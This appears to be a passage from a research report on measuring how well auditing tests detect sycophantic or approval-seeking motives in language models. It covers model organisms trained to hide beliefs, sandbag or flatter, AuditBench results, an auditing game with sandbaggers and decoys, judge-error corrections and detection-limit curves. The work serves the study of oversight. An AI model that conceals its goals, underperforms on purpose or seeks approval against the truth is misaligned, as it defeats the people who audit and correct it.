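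*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms to see how well their makers had verified the beliefs the models supposedly hide. For three families, including AuditBench, the makers had checked only behaviour. The makers of one of these, a set of models trained to underperform on purpose, wrote that their models probably don't think of themselves as doing so. For another three, the checks couldn't rule out a learned link between certain inputs and certain outputs.

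The best-supported family is models that treat the user as a particular gender and deny it when asked. Even in this family, Cooney and colleagues found that one model trained to treat the user as female treated the user as male 23% of the time. They rate Anthropic's closed model organism among the best-verified in the literature. It exploited reward-model errors that Anthropic had kept out of its training.

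Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms from Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer, and discarded any run in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They had trained the models on written reasoning as well as answers, so the models might have been reciting that reasoning. To check, they tested some organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter but wasn't mentioned. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms with a planted belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Organisms trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of the new maths questions. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because it could answer many of the questions properly without using the belief.

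All such checks are circular, as both papers discuss, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore confirm only those organisms that reveal their actual belief somewhere, and have to leave out any that hide it completely. The same holds for approval motives, so a false-negative rate measured on verified organisms probably understates how often the test would miss a well-hidden motive. The problem is worst when the test and the verification use the same evidence. Cooney and colleagues concede that their organisms, chosen for their readable reasoning, favour a detector that reads reasoning.

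How much verification a label needs depends on what the test is meant to detect. For a test of sycophantic behaviour, a model with an implanted flattery habit is a good positive. Smith and colleagues think developers can probably deal with ordinary sycophancy by measuring the behaviour and changing the training. Labels need stricter verification when the test is supposed to distinguish a model that seeks approval from one that doesn't.

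### Damaged organisms

Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the implant. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared several public collections of organisms, including AuditBench, with the models they came from. Most organisms did well on a test of general knowledge, but they generally followed instructions less precisely and had less consistent preferences than those models.

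Some of the AuditBench models also repeated their training material. The group collected 18,584 completions from Qwen organisms trained on synthetic documents, without telling them to play PRISM-4. In 15.2% of the completions, the model mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, its fictional developer. The group examined 300 of these and judged 41% to be complete non-sequiturs. If that sample is representative, about 6% of all the completions mentioned one of these names irrelevantly. When the group asked the flattery organism what had inspired an author to write a book, it credited PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personalised praise.

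The "defer to users" organism had a different fault. The original Qwen model used its thinking section correctly every time, but the organism did so only 56% of the time. At other times it filled the section with junk or left it out.

An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, in a format with no thinking section, and that this probably explained the fault. The author added that AuditBench's core results all came from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak because, for example, a model trained to be poetic or humorous will naturally follow precise instructions less well. This commenter instead described the planted quirks as too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing methods.

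These replies largely answer the complaint about broken reasoning, but they don't account for the leaked training material. Another group of researchers reported under the same post that they had found similar leaks in many other public organisms. They had built a tool that looks for text that an organism is much more likely to produce than a reference model is. An auditor using the tool identified AuditBench's hidden behaviours 73% of the time on average, better than with any other tool evaluated so far. The researchers warned that this success could mislead, because a model that had become deceptive in ordinary training wouldn't leak in this way.

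Sheshadri and colleagues had meanwhile found that some AuditBench models didn't stop at the end of an answer but went on to invent the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of 11,060 audit transcripts, almost always with models that had been through one of the two kinds of concealment training. The cause was an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs mistakenly gave the model a user's message to imitate. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were classifier errors. Three retrained models that they checked further kept 95.4% of the original model's instruction-following performance. Before the correction, a test could have seemed good at finding masked organisms merely because it reacted to invented user messages. A sham-trained control put through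 the same faulty process would have exposed this.

But a sham-trained control can't catch every side effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on sycophantic material made three of four models significantly more aware of being evaluated, with a weaker effect in the fourth. If the sycophantic content caused this, a control trained on neutral content wouldn't show the same increase in awareness. Researchers whose test might respond to evaluation awareness would also need a control that is more aware of evaluation but has no planted approval motive.

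### How wrong labels bias the error rates

The effect of wrong labels on a test's apparent accuracy is simple to calculate. Suppose that a fraction m of the supposed positives have no motive, and that the test flags these empty organisms at a rate q. Then

apparent sensitivity = (1 − m) × true sensitivity + m × q

Take a test with a true sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and suppose that 20 of 100 supposed positives are empty. The test flags 72 of the 80 real positives. If the empty organisms are just like clean models, it flags one of those 20. The total is 73 out of 100, so the test appears to have a sensitivity of 73%, and its false-negative rate appears to be 27% when it is really 10%. (All the calculations in this part are illustrations, not findings from a source.)

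Researchers could calculate the true sensitivity from the apparent one if they knew m, but the result depends heavily on its value. An apparent sensitivity of 73% implies a true sensitivity of about 81% if 10% of the positives are empty, 90% if 20% are, and 96% if 25% are. The fraction could be larger still, since six of the 13 organisms failed Kane and colleagues' screening. If those six were all empty and the seven that passed were all real, a test with 90% sensitivity would appear to have only 51% on the full set.

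Empty organisms can also make a test look more sensitive than it is. The figure of 73% assumes that the test treats an empty organism like a clean model. That is reasonable if the implant had no effect, but not if the organism flatters out of habit or the training damaged it. A test that responds to flattery or damage might flag all 20 empty organisms. With the 72 real detections, its apparent sensitivity would be 92%, slightly above its true sensitivity. A test that found only half of the real motives but flagged all 20 empty organisms for habitual flattery would score 60% when its true sensitivity was 50%.

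Mislabelled controls can do even more harm, because false-positive rates are usually small. If 10% of the supposedly clean models have a motive that the test detects 90% of the time, the test will flag 9% of the controls because they have the motive. If its true false-positive rate is 5%, it will also flag 5% of the truly clean models, or another 4.5% of the controls. The measured false-positive rate will then be 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. A developer who raised the threshold to lower this rate would make the test miss more real motives.

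## Computing false-positive and false-negative rates

Once the models have defensible labels, researchers turn thousands of answers into error rates by scoring each answer, combining each model's scores into one number, choosing a threshold, and counting the mistakes. Every choice in this process affects the result, so they should make all of them before anyone on the team learns which models carry the implant.

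### From answers to one score per model

In the first step, an LLM judge usually marks which of a model's answers are sycophantic. If it marks 28 of 200 answers, the simplest score for the model is the share marked, 14%.

A plain share works well for a motive that shows everywhere but can hide a narrow one. Suppose the 200 prompts cover 20 subjects, with ten prompts each, and the judge marks 5% of a clean model's answers. An implanted model flatters users on all ten prompts about business plans and otherwise behaves like the clean model. Its overall share is 9.75%, which doesn't stand out much. Scoring each model by its worst subject would expose the implant at once, but would also give every clean model 20 chances to look bad. About one clean model in five would have some subject with at least three marked answers out of ten. (This assumes that the marks are independent. The invented examples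 in this section are illustrations, not findings from a source.)

Either rule is defensible. The danger is that a researcher who tries both on labelled models will keep whichever makes the test look better.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of its own, which describe its verdicts on answers: the share of sycophantic answers that it marks and the share of harmless ones that it leaves unmarked. The share of all answers that it marks is

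observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an observed sycophancy rate of 14% is corrected to 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%. At that corrected rate, 106 of 1,000 answers are sycophantic. The judge marks about 95 of them and about 45 of the other 894, which adds up to the observed 140. This judge overstates the rate when fewer than a third of the answers are sycophantic and understates it when more than a third are, so it will usually make clean models look more sycophantic than they are.

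Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to LLM judges and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. People have to label a sample of answers to measure that accuracy, and a small sample makes the corrected rate less precise. If they label 100 sycophantic and 100 harmless answers in the example above, the corrected rate is 10.6%, plus or minus roughly 4.6 points, however many more answers the judge scores. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of the answers are harmless. Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing up the labels. Here it would assign about four harmless answers to every sycophantic one, which would cut the margin to about 3.7 points.

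The correction doesn't always give a more precise estimate than having people label the test answers directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it reduced the bias for all six models that Lee and colleagues examined, but none of the seven judges they tried there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from direct labelling. On an easier benchmark, even a small judge was accurate enough.

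The formula can also return impossible values. With 95% specificity, an observed rate of 3% becomes −2.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable if the specificity estimate is sound. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate rested on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with low sensitivity, which recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in a customer-facing AI agent. When such a judge reports no faults, that result puts no useful limit on the true rate.

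Applying the same correction to every model leaves the test's verdicts unchanged. The correction is linear and preserves the order of the models, so a threshold of 14% on the raw scores is equivalent to 10.6% on the corrected scores. Correction affects the error rates only if the judge is more accurate on some models than on others.

A judge's specificity could easily differ between an organism and its clean control. Suppose an implant failed and the organism is sycophantic in 5% of its answers, the same as the control, but training gave it a gushing style. If the judge's specificity is 95% on the control and 85% on the organism, it will mark about 9% of the control's answers and 19% of the organism's as sycophantic, and the test will seem to detect a motive that isn't there. Correcting each model's rate with the judge's specificity on that model brings both back to 5%.

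*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such differences for judges that marked biology answers as right or wrong. One judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 on answers from a Qwen model and 1.09 on answers from a Gemma model; a sum of 1 is no better than chance. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the excess over 1, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 2.6 points for Qwen and more than 10 for Gemma. Using one model's calibration for both could reverse their ranking and produce a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

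A judge's accuracy can vary between prompts too, which matters because many sycophancy tests compare answers given with and without pressure from the user. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then pressed them in various ways. An automatic scorer that combined rules with an LLM judge checked the answers for invented facts. It agreed with a separate LLM rater on 92% of 288 answers, but its false-positive rate was 1 in 38 under one kind of prompt and 7 in 21 under another. These counts are small, and a formal test didn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

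In 300 matched cases, telling a model it surely knew the answer raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points over a neutral request to reconsider, according to the automatic scorer's labels. The separate rater's labels showed an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. In another comparison, Crayton tried a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each prompt and got an increase of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Having the more careful rater label both sets of answers was more useful than correcting the scorer's labels, although that rater was a language model and could also have made mistakes.

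### Choosing the threshold

The score threshold determines the balance between false positives and false negatives. For example, ten clean models might score 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 16%, and ten implanted models might score 4, 7, 10, 11, 13, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 41%.

| Flag models scoring above | Clean models flagged (false-positive rate) | Implanted models flagged (sensitivity) | Implanted models passed (false-negative rate) |
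|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 9% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 12% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 16% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen implanted model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

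The area under the curve is a convenient summary, but anyone using the test has to pick one point on the curve. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, show how much this choice matters. They built an AI agent to catch customers who use a company's finetuning service to train harmful behaviour into a model. The agent audited eight maliciously finetuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and gave every audit a risk score from 0 to 10.

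With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious audits at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 6.2% at a rate of zero. With a smaller set of tools, it detected 47.7% and 45.3% at those rates, and the area under its curve was larger (0.865 against 0.811). The full set was therefore better if the company could accept a 1% false-positive rate, but far worse if it could accept no false positives.

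There were 100 benign audits, all of the same five models, so that 1% is a single audit.

The number of clean models limits how low a false-positive rate researchers can aim for. Suppose they set the threshold at the highest score among n clean models. If the next clean model is a random draw from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring highest and being falsely flagged is 1/(n + 1). That is about 17% with five clean models, 5% with 19 and 1% with 99. Even with 99, the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring model. A larger collection would let researchers set the threshold at the second- or third-highest score, which one odd model can't move as far.

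Ten scores are too few to check whether a bell curve accurately describes the top 1% of clean-model scores. A bell curve fitted to the ten clean models in the table puts the start of that top 1% at about 17%. If most scores are near zero and a few are high, as may well be true of sycophancy scores, a cutoff there would produce more false alarms than the expected 1%.

### Separate models for tuning and scoring

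A threshold chosen to fit one set of models will look more accurate on that set than on others. If a test gives random scores to five implanted and five clean models, the best threshold for those ten will classify 6.5 of them correctly on average, but it would do no better than chance on new models.

Researchers should choose the prompts, judge, combining rule and threshold using one group of organisms and controls, and measure the error rates on another. The two groups should differ in more than their random seeds, because two organisms trained on the same synthetic documents are so similar that tuning a test on one is in effect tuning it on the other. Researchers should also write down the final procedure, including how to handle garbled answers, before they see the second group's labels.

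Kane and colleagues finetune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small fraction of its weights change, because a model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster. In their own model organisms, changing 3% to 10% of the weights usually separated implanted models from controls best, but for a "laziness" implant the best range was 10% to 50%. On the AuditBench models, it was 10% to 20%. An auditor who didn't know which behaviour to expect would have to choose the fraction in advance, and would probably get a smaller separation than the best ones in the paper.

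Egler and colleagues compared nine sets of tools on the same 13 models, and their headline result is the best one at a 1% false-positive rate. Some of the winning set's lead over the others may be luck. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of AuditBench's 56 models for developing their tools and kept most of the others out of the tuning, but their overall results cover all 56. The 12 include two of the four models that defer to users. The tuning was light and mostly involved things like how to filter a tool's output, so any bias is probably small.

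### AuditBench: a hit rate without a false-positive rate

AuditBench is the largest published exercise in this area that includes sycophantic implants. Its 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it and, in most conditions, using one additional tool. The agent then submits up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a second model judges whether any of them is correct. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

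| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply whose first words the agent has supplied. "Scaffolded" means that another model writes a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts for the technique, so the agent doesn't have to think of them one at a time. Petri is an automated auditor that holds long conversations with the model and summarises them. Honesty steering alters the model's internal activity to make it more candid, but the steered models often reported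 faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as which tool the agent had. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had weaker concealment training. On models that had learned from sample conversations and had stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Most of scaffolded text completion's lead came from the document-trained models, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those models had learned by predicting raw text, and prompting them with raw text may bring back some of what they learned. The overall 58.0% is an average, so it depends on the mix of models the researchers chose.

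Three of the behaviours bear on sycophancy, and some were easier to find than others. The agent reliably identified the flattery organisms through ordinary chat, because they flatter in nearly every answer. It identified the organisms that defer to users in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts, perhaps because deference is easiest to see when a user insists on a mistaken point over several turns. Without scaffolded user sampling, it rarely found the organisms that praise only Anthropic researchers. That tool led the models to write messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and with it the agent identified one of these organisms in 15 of 16 runs and another in 14 of 16.

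Those 41 successes come from only four organisms. If the rule flagged a model when at least half of its 16 runs succeeded, a total of 41 could mean that two, three or all four were flagged. The researchers publish results for each organism, so a reader can apply such a rule, but the rule would be another choice to fix in advance.

AuditBench has no false-positive rate because every model in it has an implant. The agent's instructions state that somebody has planted a behaviour, direct it to keep searching, and encourage it to submit close to ten candidates if it has evidence for that many. An agent that put "flatters the user" on every list would correctly identify every model with a flattery implant. AuditBench's agent has to support its guesses with quotations, but a determined search through a chatbot's answers will usually find some praise to quote.

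This scoring can hide false alarms. One planted behaviour is a tone that grows peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described it accurately, but the agent often misread it as sycophancy. AuditBench counts that as a failure to find the planted behaviour. In a check of a sycophancy test, it would also be a false alarm, because nobody had planted sycophancy in that model.

To measure both error rates, the researchers would have to add clean models, including sham-trained ones, tell the agent that some models may have no implant, and let it report that it found nothing. Each run would then end in a yes or no, preferably with a confidence rating that could be used to plot an ROC curve. The hit rate would probably fall, because the agent would sometimes report nothing on an implanted model, but the remaining hits would be easier to interpret. Suppose the agent reported deference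 in 41 of 64 runs on implanted models. Petri's transcripts would be a valuable tool for this purpose if it also reported deference in 5 of 64 runs on clean models, but nearly worthless if it did so in 38. The published figure of 41 can't distinguish between these cases because it comes from runs without clean models.

### A game with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise that did include clean models. It tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, but errors are counted the same way for an approval motive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared two sandbaggers and three benign decoys, which performed normally but could have harmless habits chosen to look suspicious. A blue team of auditors, who didn't know which were which, had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging.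 Under rules fixed beforehand, the blue team won only if it put both sandbaggers at 90% or more and all three decoys at 50% or less.

In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they could also train the same five models, and nobody told them their first-phase results before it began.

| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Probability of sandbagging, phase two |
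|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In phase one it missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models, for a false-negative rate of 1/2 and a false-positive rate of 3/3. In phase two it missed a different sandbagger and flagged two of the three benign models, for rates of 1/2 and 2/3. Labeling every model benign would have classified three of the five correctly.

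If the red team had supplied only the two sandbaggers, as in a game without clean models, the first phase would have looked like a moderate success, with one of two found. With the benign models included, the auditors' probabilities turn out to have carried no useful information. Of the six possible pairs of one sandbagger and one benign model, the sandbagger had the higher probability in only two, which makes the area under the ROC curve 0.33, worse than chance. In phase two it was 0.58, counting a tie as half. (These areas are not the researchers' own calculations.)

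The table also shows that choosing a threshold after seeing the answers would be misleading. If the phase-two rule had been to flag any model above 95%, the blue team would have caught Cedar, cleared all three benign models and scored four out of five, but nobody had a reason to choose 95% in advance.

The game's thresholds probably distorted the scores as well. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated their probabilities to have a chance of winning, and both 49% figures are just below the threshold for a benign verdict. A rule that rewarded accurate probabilities would have given a more trustworthy curve.

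Some of the mistakes came from lack of time. Training a model on one correct worked example restored a sandbagger's full performance, which is how the auditors caught Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on the one task where Oak was sandbagging, and a later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak. However, the training also improved some benign models, so a large improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

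In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors flagged none of the three benign ones. Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the decoys' suspicious habits, which the trial models lacked. A false-positive rate therefore depends on which clean models are used as well as on the test, and 0/3 and 3/3 could both be fair results for much the same auditing methods. Taylor and colleagues do not offer either figure as an estimate of the rate, because ten models and one team of auditors are too small a sample.

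## Measuring detection against implant strength

A test's false-negative rate depends on which implanted models researchers choose, just as its false-positive rate depends on which clean models they choose. One reason is that implants differ in strength, or dose. A model that flatters users in most of its answers is easier to detect than one that does so only slightly more often than its starting model.

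Suppose a test flags 16% of organisms with weak implants, 53% of those with moderate ones, 89% of those with strong ones and 98% of those with very strong ones. Researchers who built equal numbers of weak and moderate organisms would report a sensitivity of about 34%. Others who built equal numbers of strong and very strong ones would report about 93% for the same test at the same threshold. Neither figure would tell a developer whether the test could find a faint implant. (These percentages come from a curve worked out below. The invented examples and calculations in this section are illustrations, not findings from a source.)

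Results are more informative when they give the probability of detection at each implant strength. Researchers can plot these probabilities as a curve and read off the detection limit, the weakest implant that the test detects with a stated probability, such as 90%.

### Ways to grade an implant

To draw the curve, researchers need organisms that carry the same implant at different strengths. They can vary several things to get them.

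| What researchers vary | How it works | Why it is a poor measure of strength by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sycophantic training examples | Mix sycophantic and ordinary examples in different proportions | A small share of a large dataset can still be thousands of examples |
| Training steps | Save copies of the model as training proceeds | The side effects of training can build up too |
| Adapter scale | Multiply the adapter's weights by a factor between 0 and 1 | Behaviour may hardly change over part of the range |
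| Breadth of the trigger | Train the model to flatter on one subject, several or all | The model may flatter just as reliably within a narrow subject |
| Steering at run time | Push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answers | Too strong a push breaks the model |

Scaling an adapter is cheap, because one trained organism supplies the whole series. The weights of each copy are

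scaled weights = starting weights + q × (change made by the adapter)

so q = 0 gives back the untouched model and q = 1 the full organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, did this with a Llama model that they had trained to choose more aggressive treatment for younger patients. At full strength, it gave the biased answer to 72% of the relevant medical questions. At q = 0.8 the rate was no lower, and it fell below the researchers' minimum only at 0.6 and under. Anyone who had labelled the q = 0.8 copy "80% strength" would have been wrong.

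The side effects followed a different pattern. The model's medical accuracy, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the starting model, recovered from 0.82 to 0.97 as the researchers scaled the adapter down. A test that reacts to damage could therefore produce a smooth curve against q that had little to do with the implant.

Breadth, the range of subjects on which a model flatters, is separate from how readily it flatters. In the earlier example of an organism that flattered users only about business plans, the flattery rate exceeded the clean model's by 95 percentage points on that subject but by less than 5 points overall. Researchers should report both figures, since a test's success will depend on how many of its prompts meet the trigger condition. Wang and colleagues similarly measured biased answers on questions with the trigger and on matched questions without it.

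### From a setting to a measured dose

The same steering coefficient can have very different effects on two models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two open models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activity at one layer, multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength. They measured how often each model agreed with a user's stated view on philosophical questions. A vector built to control sycophancy, applied in the direction away from it, lowered this rate by 8.9 points in Gemma 2 27B with a coefficient of 2,000, and by 20.9 points in Qwen 3 32B with a coefficient of only 200.

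The researchers were trying to reduce sycophancy, but anyone steering a model to increase it would face the same problem of scale and would also need to check that steering hadn't damaged the model. Sycophancy didn't rise or fall steadily over the full range of coefficients, and at the strongest setting for Qwen, some vectors broke the model. One left it repeating "the truth that is the truth". On questions with two options, a broken model picks the user's option about half the time, so if the starting model had done so only 10% of the time, breaking it would look like an implant that raised sycophancy by 40 percentage points.

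Researchers therefore need to convert every setting into a dose that they have measured. A simple choice is

dose = organism's sycophancy rate − starting model's sycophancy rate

on prompts that the test never uses. If the organism is sycophantic in 34% of its answers and the starting model in 12%, the dose is 22 points. Where there is a sham-trained control, subtracting its rate instead removes the general effects of the training.

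Dose has to be measured on different prompts from the ones the test uses. If both used the same prompts, an organism that happened to flatter more than usual on them would get both a higher dose and a higher test score, and detection would appear to follow dose more closely than it really does.

Kane and colleagues measured this kind of excess when they screened the AuditBench organisms, but they used it only to decide which ones to include.

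The measured dose also has a margin of error. In the example, the dose is 22 points, plus or minus about 8 with 200 prompts per model, or about 2.5 with 2,000. If the margins are wide, some organisms with a true dose of 15 points will have similar measured doses to others with a true dose of 25, and the fitted curve will look shallower than the real one.

Judge errors also shrink the measured dose. When a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would turn a true dose of 26 points into an observed dose of about 22.

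The unit used to measure implant strength also matters. Qwen 3 32B already agreed with the user 84% of the time, so no implant could raise its rate by more than 16 points. Log-odds avoid this ceiling, but they can rank doses differently from the agreement rate. Kelkar and colleagues found that steering Qwen towards the role of a judge or a sceptic lowered its log-odds of agreeing with the user by similar amounts, 1.70 and 1.82 on average. The agreement rate fell by only 4.4 points with the judge vector but by 18.1 with the sceptic vector. The two measures can differ because a model can become much less inclined towards an answer and still choose it. Researchers should therefore choose a unit before they see how the test performs.

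A habit can produce the same excess rate as a motive, so to grade an approval motive, researchers should measure the dose on prompts where the two lead to different choices. The dose is then the excess rate at which the organism chooses whatever would win approval. Højmark and colleagues made a small measurement of this kind with 54 new conflicts.

### The response curve

Once every organism has a dose and a verdict, researchers can fit a curve to the results. A common S-shaped form is

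P(flag at dose d) = g + (1 − g − m) / (1 + exp(−b(d − d50)))

The false-positive rate is g, which researchers fix by testing models with a dose of zero, and m is the miss rate that remains however strong the implant becomes. The curve climbs from a floor of g to a ceiling of 1 − m. It is halfway between them at a dose of d50, and b sets how steeply it rises.

Take g = 5%, m = 0, b = 0.2 per point and d50 = 20 points. The formula gives the following results.

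| Dose (points of excess sycophancy) | Probability that the test flags the model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 52.5% |
| 30 | 88.7% |
| 40 | 98.3% |

The 90% detection limit is the implant strength d at which the left-hand side equals 0.90. The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − d50))) must then equal 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, which is odds of 8.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of 8.5 is 2.14, and dividing by 0.2 gives 10.7 points above d50. The detection limit is therefore 30.7, or about 31 points. The test flags a model with a 5-point implant only 9.5% of the time, less than twice the false-positive rate.

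The formula slightly overstates the rate at a dose of zero. It gives 6.7% instead of g, the 5% rate for clean models, because the S-shaped part of the curve hasn't quite reached its floor. Using the logarithm of the dose avoids this. If the new curve has the same steepness at 20 points, it gives exactly 5% at zero, 5.4% at 5 points and a 90% detection limit of about 34 points. The two versions would be hard to tell apart from a few dozen verdicts, but their relative difference is largest for faint implants. Results from strong implants are therefore a poor basis for claims about weak ones.

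An organism's measured dose can fall below zero by chance, and a negative number has no logarithm. Researchers who use log dose would need a rule for such organisms before fitting the curve.

The ceiling can matter even more than the floor. If m is 5%, the detection limit in the first version rises from 31 to 34 points. If m is more than 10%, there is no 90% detection limit, because the test would miss more than a tenth of implants at any strength. That could happen if some training recipes produced organisms that the test can't detect. Someone who assumed m was zero could still fit a curve and report a limit that doesn't exist.

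Fitting a curve uses every result to estimate the detection rate at every dose, provided the curve has roughly the right shape. A method that needs no formula is to sort the organisms into weak, medium and strong groups and report the share flagged in each. *How hit/miss models work*, Statistical Engineering's guide to the statistics of materials inspection, calls this kind of grouping inefficient. Narrow groups contain too few cases to give a precise rate, and wide ones mix cases of different sizes.

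### Detection limits from materials inspection

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft and bridges have used such curves for decades. They make specimens with cracks of known size, inspect them, and plot the probability of detection against crack size. In a sycophancy test, an organism corresponds to a cracked specimen, a clean control to an uncracked one, and dose to crack size.

According to AFGROW, a source on crack growth in aircraft, Alan Berens and Peter Hovey found in 1981 that a lognormal curve, which uses the logarithm of crack size, fitted at least as well as the eight alternatives. The US Air Force generally adopted this curve, which is practically indistinguishable from the log-odds curve. The main guide to the method is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A, which covers planning trials,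 preparing specimens and analysing results.

Inspection data also have floors and ceilings. In Statistical Engineering's *POD Floor-Ceiling*, background noise makes inspectors report a few very small cracks, so the curve can't start at zero. In another dataset, from Statistical Engineering's *LogLikelihood Ratio test for POD ceiling*, the best-fitting curve levels off at 84%, so no crack size has a 90% chance of detection. The standard analysis then produces a warning that the model is wrong. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has guidance on including false calls when fitting the curve, which is equivalent to using results from clean models to help estimate g.

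Any limit estimated from a finite set of specimens is uncertain, so inspectors add a margin. They write a90 for the crack size with a 90% chance of detection, and a90/95 for an upper 95% confidence bound on that size. If many teams repeated the trial and each calculated an a90/95, at least 95% of their values should be no smaller than the true a90. Statistical Engineering's *How Well do POD models work* checked this by simulating 100 trials with 60 specimens each, and a90/95 was no smaller than the true a90 in about 95% of them.

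The same margin can be worked out for the curve above. Suppose researchers test 15 organisms at each of four doses (10, 20, 30 and 40 points). Their best estimate of the detection limit will be near 31 points, but the upper 95% bound will typically be about 36. These figures come from a large-sample approximation that treats g and m as known. The researchers can then claim with 95% confidence that the test finds at least 90% of implants of 36 points, but only for organisms like those tested.

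Detection limits also mean little without the false-positive rate. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) states that two inspection methods are comparable only if their false-alarm rates are the same. Suppose the sycophancy test above also flagged, at random, 26% of the models it now passes. Its false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 30%, and its 90% detection limit would fall from 31 to 29 points. The lower limit would look like an improvement, even though the random flags add no information about any model.

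If researchers keep a test's scores as well as its verdicts, they can work out the false-positive rate and detection limit for any threshold without training another organism. Verdicts alone give these figures only for the threshold that was used. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) distinguishes "hit/miss" data from data that record the strength of the signal, and notes that a threshold turns the second kind into the first. Suppose a test's average score is 5 plus 0.4 for every point of dose, and scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 4. A threshold of 12 gives a false-positive rate of 4% and a 90% detection limit of about 30 points. Raising the threshold to 14 cuts the false-positive rate to 1.2% but raises the limit to about 35 points.

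*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) describes how, in aircraft maintenance, experts first set a critical crack size, and engineers then choose a threshold that detects it with 90% probability at 95% confidence. The review warns that this can waste some of a test's value if nobody considers the decisions that will follow from the results. Sycophancy has no agreed critical level. A developer who decided that a 10-point excess was unacceptable would find the test above inadequate, because it flags such models only 16% of the time, but one who cared only about 40-point implants might be satisfied with it.

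### What graded studies have found

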